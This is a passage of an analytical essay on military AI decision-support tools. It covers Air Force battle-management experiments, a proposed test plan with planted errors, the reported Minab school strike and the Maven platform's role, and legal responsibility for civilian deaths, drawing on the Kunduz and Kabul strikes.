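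The human score of 48% also needs context. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers deliberately took participants beyond their normal training, giving them an hour to solve problems involving land, sea, space and cyber forces as well as aircraft. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. For security reasons, everyone worked with unclassified imitations of the real networks and data. Humans and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which many of the humans forgot or misremembered under pressure. The winning company had converted every spreadsheet and text into a form its software could handle.

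Ohlund has a reasonable case for testing people this way, since a real war would also bring unfamiliar problems. But the experiment partly measured who remembers 20 pages better. A well-organised reference sheet for the crews might have narrowed the gap and would have cost much less than a new AI system.

Some tools handled weather badly in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the infrared problem has gone away. Ohlund's statement that his team observed no hallucinations doesn't show this either, because a plan can be unsound without containing anything invented.

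All these results come from the Air Force, which ran the experiments and evaluated the plans. In its accounts, it doesn't identify the judges, define "viable" precisely or say whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Ohlund cautioned that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

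### Speed or supervision

The published measures cover time, the number of options and the share that were sound, but not how many unsound options the operators caught. DASH 2 was a good opportunity to measure this because three in ten of one tool's recommendations were invalid. If the battle managers accepted most of those, their faster decisions included many invalid ones. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork, so it may have an unpublished answer.

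In MASH, airmen and Space Force members acted as "expert evaluators" who looked for limitations in the tools, as Henley described in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. The developers sat directly behind them and changed the software in response. This is a good way to improve a tool, but people whose job that day is to find faults will probably find more than an officer on an ordinary night shift. They were also judging software they had helped to shape.

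The Air Force announced another DASH experiment in September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. It compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools, and the rules of engagement changed while the crews were working. The announcement gave no performance figures. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports Ohlund as saying that the experimenters were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems test judgement better, but they also make an agreed scoring standard more important.

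In July, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall suggested using intensive simulation to monitor operators and check whether their interventions were necessary, according to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026). Such a check would expose officers who reject good advice, but it would also have to count the times officers should have intervened and didn't.

Kendall added that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", provided one is confident that it is better. The DASH results can't justify that confidence. They compare plans made in simulations, with the humans working in unfamiliar conditions, and they don't show how often the best tool and an attentive officer together would have approved a bad strike.

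### Whether airmen trust the tools

Much of the public discussion in 2026 has been about getting airmen to trust AI. Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reports that Kendall thinks simulations and exercises will be key to trust between operators and drone wingmen. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. In September, Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, quoted Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the company Epirus, who stressed on a conference panel about counter-drone defences how much trust matters when a crew has only seconds to respond.

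Distrust can make a tool useless. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes an earlier test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. In DASH 3, by contrast, First Lt. Ashley Nguyen arrived sceptical and came to trust the tools more, although she said some of their outputs were only about "80% solutions". Her trust seems sensible because she treated the outputs as a starting point and expected to improve them.

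Participants' enthusiasm for the tools is less informative. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the 711th Wing, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that participants would love to have them "tomorrow". She also predicted that human-machine teams would outperform any person or machine alone. Vaccaro's review shows that this is far from guaranteed, and the DASH figures can't confirm it because the Air Force has not published results for people alone, machines alone and teams on the same set of problems.

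A more useful measure of trust is how the crew responds when the tool gets worse. Testers could secretly lower the tool's accuracy halfway through a simulated shift and see whether the crew starts checking its output more often. If the crew keeps accepting its recommendations at the same rate, they trust it out of habit.

### A test plan

The battle manager's air force could run a small test of her tool. In this hypothetical plan, 20 battle managers each work through 60 simulated cases, half with the tool and half without. Ten start with the tool and ten without it, and each group uses the tool on the batch of cases that the other handles without it, so that neither practice nor an easy batch favours one condition. The software also runs alone on all 60 cases. Developers may not see the cases beforehand or change the software during the test.

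Judges from another unit score every decision without knowing who or what made it. They need a written standard, and two of them should score each decision separately. If they often disagree about which decisions are sound, a difference of a few points between the human's and the machine's scores is little evidence that either decides better.

Each battle manager's 30 cases with the tool include five planted wrong recommendations, which makes 100 wrong and 500 right recommendations across the group. One of the planted errors is the wrong merge from the running example. The commander signs the pass marks before anyone sees a result, because afterwards people can always find some measure that improved.

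| Condition | What changes | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Wrong merges, repeated messages counted twice | At least 88 of 100 caught; at most 15 of 500 right recommendations rejected |
| Degraded sensors | Receiver off; old radar library; data link three minutes late | At least as many right decisions as without the tool |
| Time pressure | One minute to decide instead of three | Share of planted errors caught falls by no more than 10 percentage points |
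| Unfamiliar situations | Cases new to both developers and crews | At least as many right decisions as without the tool |
| Tool failure | The tool stops in the middle of a shift | As many right decisions as crews who never had it |

The mark of 88 allows for chance. If the air force wants battle managers to catch at least 80% of errors, 80 catches out of 100 isn't enough, because the true rate would still quite likely be lower. With 88, the plausible range starts just above 80%. The limit of 15 is set in the same way, to keep the plausible range for the true rejection rate below 5%. Both margins should be a little wider, since five answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of five people.

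The other conditions need their own cases, with enough planted errors to measure the catch rate. Testers need about 80 planted errors in each condition to distinguish reliably between a catch rate of 80% and one of 60%. A smaller test would detect only very large differences, and testers should state this limit in their report.

Even a passing result would probably overstate how well crews catch errors. One wrong recommendation in six is far more than a good tool would make, and people notice common errors more easily than rare ones. Some battle managers should therefore also work a long, quiet shift with a single error in it. This is a slow way to collect data, because a whole shift produces one data point, but it most closely resembles the real job.

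Testing the software alone is a better way to measure very rare errors than testing it with crews. If a tool never labels an airliner hostile in 100 runs, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 runs without a failure. A computer can do those overnight, whereas 20 battle managers would have to work through 150 cases each. It therefore makes sense to run the tool alone on thousands of cases and use crews only for those where it failed or came close.

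### Retesting after each update

A test result applies only to the version tested. If the old version gets 950 of 1,000 archived cases right and the new one gets 960, the update may have corrected 40 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. The new errors are especially dangerous because they occur in cases where crews have learned to rely on the tool. In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed experimentally that, for this reason, an update that makes an AI more accurate can make its human partner's decisions worse.

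The testers should therefore compare the two versions case by case and show the crews where the answers have changed. A full crew test after every minor correction would be excessive and would tempt suppliers to delay useful repairs. A workable rule is to replay the archive after every change and, if any recommended action changes, have a few battle managers try the affected cases. A new language model, sensor or merging rule requires the full test again.

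Interchangeable software makes this testing harder. Ohlund wants the Air Force to be able to replace a program whenever a better one appears, an approach Maj. Gen. Cropsey calls "disposable software", according to DefenseScoop. A chain of three tools with three candidates for each position has 27 possible combinations. Testing the nine tools separately would not reveal that one writes "unknown" where the next requires a blank. The air force should approve particular combinations and let units use only those.

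The old version has to remain available until the new one passes, and the contract must allow this. Sometimes that will be impossible, because the old version has a security flaw or because the government has ordered its removal, as with Claude in the Pentagon. The battle managers then have to work without the tool for a while, so it is worth repeating the test in which the tool stops mid-shift, even when the software hasn't changed.

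## Tracing a failure back to its causes

Retesting guards against a bad software update, but not against a database entry that was correct when entered and became wrong years later. By most accounts, an entry like that led US forces to fire on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The attack was a planned missile strike in an air campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. That decision is very different from sending fighters to look at an aircraft, but an investigator would trace it the same way, working backwards from the result to the data and asking at each link which record or check would have prevented the failure.

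### What officials have confirmed

The US government has confirmed very little. The Pentagon said in March that it was investigating. Adm. Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command (Centcom) ran the campaign, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. He also confirmed that the US was using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data, as Amnesty International notes, and said that humans made the final decisions. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In late June he was still saying "I don't think it was us", according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

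The evidence that the US fired is nevertheless strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), NPR's host says NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the US responsible.

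The number of missiles is less certain. Bloomberg's sources report two Tomahawks, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three. It matters more for tracing the error that the school was a separate target. Amnesty found that the missiles struck it individually, in an attack that also hit 12 structures in the neighbouring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. This points to an error in the target list rather than the guidance fault that a stray missile would have suggested.

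Almost everything known about how the building got onto that list comes from unnamed people describing an investigation the Pentagon has not released. Their accounts mostly agree, but the same few officials may have talked to several newsrooms. Many outlets also only repeat a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, so ten matching articles may come from only two or three sources.

### How many people died

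Death counts differ because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and doctors could identify some of the dead only by DNA. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, based its count on names. It also records the figures that the Minab prosecutor announced in April, when he lowered an earlier Iranian total of 168. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, gives a higher figure from Iranian state media, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* gives 175 in its headline.

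| Count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 students |
| Drop Site News, in an interview carried by WBOI | At least 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157; Associated Press gives its upper limit as 168 | 123 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Not given separately |
| Iranian state media, early total | 168 | Not given separately |
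| Newswav | 175 | Not given separately |
| State media, in Cohen and colleagues | At least 182 | 168 |

The last row probably comes from somebody mistaking the early total of 168 for the number of children and adding the teachers to it. Airwars' minimum of 157 is the best-supported figure because each of those victims is named.

### An old label and a lost note

The school building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Military Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty show a wall separating the school from the base went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Newser mentions playground markings visible from 2017, and the school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. Anyone can check these facts without relying on an unnamed official.

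In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed and recorded that the site had changed. The analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. An official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. If so, that should have been enough to take it off the list, whereas a note about "changes" would only have been a reason to look again.

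The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which is at the centre of this failure, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is supposed to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years late. In 2020, GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data were 10 or 20 years old. The entry for the school was therefore unlikely to be the only bad one. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, a DIA spokesperson referred in general terms to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

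The New York Times reported that the pictures used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the wall had stood for at least three years and the playground markings had been visible for two. If these dates are right, the old pictures already contained this evidence, so their age explains less of the failure than it first seems to. A reviewer needed an earlier picture for comparison, or a reason to doubt the label. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison.

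A check against the Pentagon's "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites might also have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. He said work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. Unlike most of the other witnesses, Bryant gave his name, but he has reason to be critical of the people who cut his old office.

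The most damaging allegation, reported by Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the platform staff use to develop targets.

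The diagnosis depends on whether the commander received the warning. If the note was missing, the data failed and the commander had little chance of catching the error, but a commander who read "re-verify this" and went ahead made a decision. To distinguish these cases, an investigator needs a log of each warning showing who dismissed it and the reason they gave. The investigator would also want to know how many targets carried the same warning, since officers tend to ignore an alert that appears on nearly everything.

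### Reviews that started from the same label

The US military has a procedure for this problem, called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. Vetting is optional, and according to The Decoder it remains unclear whether anyone started it for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but that comment only describes what should have happened. Centcom did review its targets beforehand in some form. A signed vetting record, if one exists, would establish whether the school was vetted.

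Many people also reviewed the target, including intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's account. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. These reviewers were in much the same position as a battle manager who sees one track labelled "possibly military". A lawyer asked whether a Revolutionary Guard base is a lawful target will correctly answer yes. Either nobody in that chain was responsible for checking whether the site was still a base, or whoever checked relied on the same entry.

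High confidence is consistent with ignored warnings because the warnings concerned the age of the data and did not identify the building as a school. People can be sure of a fact while knowing that nobody has checked it recently.

Time pressure made this worse. After diplomatic talks collapsed, staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. Zee News reports that Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

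Staffing cuts removed another check. Civilian-harm specialists map who lives and works around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it looked at the Minab site. If a quick look at each of 1,000 targets took ten minutes, including a search of public maps, the work would take 167 hours, or a little over two working days for ten people and about 21 for one. Even a full team might have spent its time on other targets, so this does not show that the cuts caused the strike. But the cuts did make it nearly impossible for the team to look at every target.

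Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, thinks the shortage began earlier. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for it in 2017. He also said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The two claims are compatible, because a command short of targeting staff can still choose to strike fewer targets.

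### What Maven contributed

The reporting does not show that AI chose the school, though much of the public argument has been about whether it did. The site had carried a military label for years before Maven's language models existed, and that old label is enough to explain why it became a target. In March 2026, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake. Former military officials told Semafor that the people who had fed Maven stale data were to blame. According to Newser's summary, current AI tools also play a smaller part in targeting fixed military sites.

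The case that Maven played a larger role rests on what it did in the campaign generally. The Washington Post reported that it generated and prioritised targets, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, the language model inside it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if both claims are right, they don't show where this target came from. Maven may have copied the site from an existing list, raised its priority, or nominated it as a new target from the old data. The public evidence best fits the first possibility but doesn't rule out the others. A log entry giving the time and origin of the nomination would show which one happened.

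Maven's record at recognising objects does not show what caused the failure either. Military Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That is a poor result, but nothing published suggests that image recognition software misidentified the school as a base.

A more credible criticism is that people trusted Maven to do something it did not do. The Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. When no flag appeared, they seem to have taken that as a sign that the intelligence was sound. This form of automation bias is an error of omission, which training did not reduce in the laboratory.

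Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding errors in that data, and that there was no evidence its software had failed, Hindustan Times reports. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, but documents could confirm its claim about its duties. The contract and training material would show whether anyone had told the staff that Maven checked the age of its data. If nobody had, the fault lies mostly with the command that let the belief spread. Palantir's answer would look much weaker if a trainer or salesman had suggested that Maven made this check.

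The software could also have been accurate in every detail but badly designed for this job. Showing a seven-year-old classification in the same way as one from last week makes it easy to treat them alike. The battle manager's display described earlier has an age column for this reason.

### Which check would have stopped it

The table sets out the chain and the status of each claim. "Open evidence" means satellite images, public websites or other material that outsiders can examine.

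| Link | Standing of the claim | Record or check that would have caught it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site had become a school | Open evidence | Comparison with public maps and school listings | Data |
| The target database still called it a Guard facility | Unnamed officials | An expiry date, after which nobody can use the entry | Data |
| The 2019 note stayed in a separate tool | Unnamed officials | Automatic matching of notes and targets by coordinates | Data |
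| The no-strike list was out of date | A named former official | A published date for the last full update | Data, staffing |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Unnamed officials | A warning that blocks approval until a named officer gives a reason | Review |
| Target vetting may not have taken place | Unknown | A signed vetting record before a target can enter the plan | Review |
| Every reviewer relied on the same label | Unnamed officials | One reviewer who sees a current picture without the label | Review |
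| Staff expected Maven to find stale data | Unnamed officials; Palantir disputes that this was its job | "Age of data not checked" on the screen | Tool, training |
| No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | Unnamed officials | A count of targets that nobody on the team had examined | Staffing |

Any one of several of these checks would have prevented the strike, so it is hard to name a single cause. An investigator can still remove one factor at a time and consider what would have happened, as with the rule that merged two signals into one aircraft. If somebody had corrected the database entry, the strike would not have happened, whatever software the planners used. Without Maven, the entry would still have been wrong, and the building would probably still have been a target. But staff working by hand could hardly have prepared 1,000 strikes so fast, so the school might have come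 up later, after somebody had checked the target again. Maven may therefore have contributed by speeding up the planning, even if every output matched its data.

The blocking warning is the most promising of the checks because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing a wall in a photograph. If 300 of 1,000 targets had carried the warning and comparing each with fresh imagery took half an hour, the work would have taken 150 hours, or 15 hours each for ten analysts. A commander in a hurry could have struck the other 700 targets first and left the rest for two days. Any missile launchers among those 300 might have moved or fired in the meantime, but a building that had stood in the same place since before 2013 would very likely still have been there.

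### The inquiry

After a strike, US forces normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it did. In the third, analysts (usually from the DIA) review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the US was responsible. As of early July nobody had ordered the third stage, and his sources called this delay unprecedented for a strike of this importance.

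A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. A general from outside Centcom led it. This explanation has some merit, because the DIA runs the database that contained the error and would have been examining its own work. But one of Cohen's sources said that the third stage and the investigation could have proceeded at the same time. The source also said that Centcom had restricted access to the investigation, and other sources said that only a handful of officers could see what the interviewed service members had reported. US forces were still striking Iran at the time, and the officers choosing the next targets would have benefited most from that information.

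The investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. The official said the delay since then was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years. By comparison, after killing ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

By October the Pentagon still had not published the report. Advisers to Hegseth had told some staff that it would not be released before the November midterm elections were over, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon spokesman said it was ongoing.

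The House version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion, so the 30 days would not begin while the investigation is officially still open. The Senate's draft also sought to compel release. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in mid-October, and more than 70 Democratic lawmakers had just written to Hegseth for answers.

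Outsiders have reached conclusions without the report. Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the military's preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war, because the US had clearly not taken all feasible precautions. In September a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where another strike killed 22 people. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. A White House spokeswoman said that the council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

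### More software, fewer specialists

Centcom changed its procedures before publication. It made dozens of changes to Maven with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's account of Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Planners also use more public information and have stronger procedures for updating a target's file before a strike.

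These changes address the right problem. Comparing targets with public maps, as some targeting experts had suggested to the Los Angeles Times, would probably have flagged the school. A person familiar with the new functions told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies, but that is hard to judge without knowing how many they missed. Centcom could measure this by giving Maven the files of 50 sites known to have changed from military to civilian use, with the old labels left in place, and counting how many it flags.

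Even with the new checks, Maven cannot correct the authoritative database itself, so an error it finds will stay there until a person fixes the entry, and a planner who uses the database without Maven will still see the old label. The staff who relied on Maven in February to catch stale data now have a better reason to rely on it, even though the new checks will miss some cases. If commanders did bypass the warnings they had, another warning will help only if it is harder to bypass.

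There are now fewer people who might act on such a warning. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed how the department was carrying out its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. According to Military Times, the review found that staff had left or moved to other work and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

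The inspector general also found that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wants the Pentagon to review its operations for cases where AI-assisted systems misidentified a target and civilians died as a result. Such a review requires strike records that can be searched together, so that reviewers who learn that one target file relied on a picture from 2019 can find the others that did.

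## Assigning responsibility after harm

Who is held responsible for the deaths depends on what can be proved about each person involved, and a criminal court requires different proof from a disciplinary board or a claim against a government. Identifying every strike that relied on an old picture would not be enough to settle the question.

Suppose the invented case happens in wartime and ends badly. The fighters reach the aircraft at night, in cloud, and their crews can see only its lights. The regional air commander sees "possibly military, 64% hostile" and declares the aircraft hostile, and a senior officer permits fire. The aircraft turns out to be an airliner with a failed transponder.

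### What each kind of responsibility requires

| Kind | What somebody has to prove | Who decides | Effect of reasonable reliance on a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | This person did or ordered the act with the required state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | A national, military or international court | Usually defeats the charge |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime; the commander had effective control, knew or should have known, and failed to prevent or punish it | The same courts | Usually leaves no crime by a subordinate |
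| Military discipline | This person broke a rule or neglected a duty | Mostly the chain of command | Defeats a charge of carelessness, but not of breaking a specific rule |
| State responsibility | The state's forces or officials broke an international obligation | Other states, international courts, claims bodies | Often leaves the claim standing |

The war crime of attacking civilians normally requires intent to attack them, and the regional commander thought he was attacking a military aircraft. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact rules out liability if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. The US has not joined that court. US military courts can also try lesser offences, such as involuntary manslaughter and negligent homicide, but someone who reasonably relied on a tool was not negligent.

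The regional commander may not have acted reasonably in relying on the tool's score. The ICRC considers it unlikely that an officer who relies solely on one tool's output has met the duty to assess information from all available sources. Even a correct score of 64% would have left a 36% chance that the people on board meant no harm. If the score had been 98% and air traffic control's answer had been consistent with it, he would have a much better defence.

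Command responsibility concerns crimes by subordinates, so a tool's failure alone does not trigger it. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. A prosecutor would then have to rely on the commander's own acts, such as ordering the unit to use a tool he knew was faulty.

A claim against the state does not usually depend on what any one officer intended. Under Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The claimant still has to show a violation. Suppose a military liaison officer had the airliner's flight plan, but nobody passed it on to the regional commander. The state still had the information and arguably failed to take a feasible precaution. The same argument applies to the analyst's note about the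 school in Minab. If everybody had done everything feasible, there might be no violation, and the families would depend on the government's goodwill for compensation.

Governments often pay compensation without accepting responsibility. In 1996 the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Iran Air Flight 655, but did not admit legal liability.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Two US air attacks from before the current tools illustrate these distinctions. On 3 October 2015 the crew of an AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to CENTCOM (2016), the crew had mistaken it for an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away. On 29 August 2021 a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. Staff had watched the car for eight hours and believed the driver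 was preparing to attack the airport, where a bomber had killed 13 US service members three days earlier.

| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 42 | 10, including seven children |
| Investigators | Three generals from outside Afghanistan | Central Command, then the Air Force's inspector general |
| Evidence | More than 65 witnesses; over 3,000 pages of documents | For the inspector general, 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved |
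| Published | A redacted report, after nearly seven months | A fact sheet; later, 66 partly redacted pages of the first inquiry |
| Legal finding | Some personnel broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict; no war crime | No violation of law |
| Punished | 16 people, by administrative measures | Nobody |

After Kunduz, 16 people, including a general, faced measures ranging from counselling and retraining to written reprimands and removal from command. RFE/RL reports that nobody faced a court-martial. The US made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. In effect, it found that its forces had broken the law of armed conflict but that no individual had committed a war crime. Central Command said that term is typically reserved for intentional acts, and that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital.

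The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the deaths of 10 civilians in a Kabul drone strike to execution errors, confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. The inspector general, Lt. Gen. Sami Said, called the strike an "aggregate process breakdown" and found that no individual's conduct amounted to criminal negligence, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He left discipline to the chain of command. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby later said there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability", CBS News reported in *No troops will be charged in Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*.

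Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects to treating the errors as honest mistakes made in the moment, because a drone strike involves complex analysis by many people, whereas a soldier at a checkpoint has seconds to judge a speeding car. That is a fair objection to an inquiry that recommended only modest changes, but it does not identify anyone to punish. The staff were also still wrong after eight hours of watching, so extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for contrary evidence.

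The official accounts of both attacks describe human mistakes, and neither mentions a tool that recommended the target. People can therefore cause a disaster without such tools, even when each person's share of the fault seems too small to punish. Software increases the number of people who contribute to an attack, and some of them work for a company.

### Whether recklessness is enough

Much of the argument about Kunduz concerned recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) describes the killings as reckless or negligent, but not purposeful. It quotes John Sifton of Human Rights Watch, who called the lack of criminal charges "inexplicable" and said there were legal precedents for prosecuting reckless acts as war crimes.

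Some case law and scholarship support his view. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, find significant evidence that some wartime "mistakes" are criminal and argue that recklessness can satisfy the intent requirement. But the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise, which most lawyers read as excluding recklessness. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) adds that the case for recklessness rests mainly on the rulings of international tribunals, while states have the primary responsibility for trying these offences. A US court-martial could therefore reach a different conclusion.

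Decision-support tools can make recklessness easier to prove because they put a number on the risk. If the regional commander saw the 64% figure and approved the attack without waiting for air traffic control, the log shows that he knew about the doubt. He could still argue that the risk was justified because the aircraft was two minutes from a city. A court could not judge that argument without a record of how much time he had and which checks were available.

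Responsibility is harder to assign when each decision carries only a small risk. Suppose 3% of a tool's target recommendations are wrong and a commander approves 100 attacks with no further check. No single approval looks reckless, but there is a 95% chance that at least one attack hits the wrong target. Criminal trials usually examine one attack, so they may miss a danger that is obvious across the whole campaign. Hathaway and Khan argue that states also have a duty to prevent certain mistakes. Their argument is more useful here because a state can change a process that keeps producing such mistakes.

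### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines cause harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. To be responsible, he wrote, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can meet these conditions because the manual describes what the machine will do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning after delivery can change its own rules. His example is a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his firm loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this behaviour, and the building's staff did not choose it.

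Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be blamed. Programmers who were not negligent are not at fault, since they may have disclosed the risk of wrong targets and could not predict every choice of a system built to choose for itself. The commanding officer might be held responsible, as he would be for artillery shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once the weapon really selects its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

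Neither argument applies easily to decision support. Sparrow himself accepts that human approval of lethal force avoids the problem in the short to medium term, though he expects the speed of combat to force people out of the decision. In the invented case, the battle manager and the regional commander both had alternatives. The software's mistake came from a fixed rule about directions that differ by less than two degrees. An engineer wrote that rule and anyone could have examined it, so the failure was predictable, and the people who could have predicted it may be to blame.

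A language model is closer to the machine Matthias describes because nobody can predict each answer. But testers can measure its error rate, and an officer who fields it knowing that rate has accepted the risk much as an artillery commander does. The comparison with artillery does not hold if the model fails in a kind of situation that no reasonable test would have included.

Sparrow pointed out that responsibility can be unclear even when a human approves an attack. He described a pilot who relies on software to combine radar and other data into icons marked friend or foe, and asked whether the pilot is still responsible if the icons are wrong. Matthias's conditions suggest that the pilot is responsible for the choice to fire but not for facts he had no way to check, so someone else must be responsible for the wrong icon.

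Matthias also considered having a human expert verify every output. His example was software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and he pointed out that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. The same is true of a tool that nominates 1,000 targets a day. Commanders want it because their staff cannot examine that many by hand, so the staff's approval is weak evidence that anyone judged each target.

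Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, raised a broader objection on a 2023 panel, that it becomes impossible to separate the influence of people and machines on a decision (as summarized by Woodcock (2023) in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) similarly warns that spreading agency across people and software can obscure responsibility. Klonowska is probably right that the two influences can't be separated within an officer's mind, but an investigator can still separate what the software produced from what the officer did with it if someone recorded both.

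### Replies to the gap

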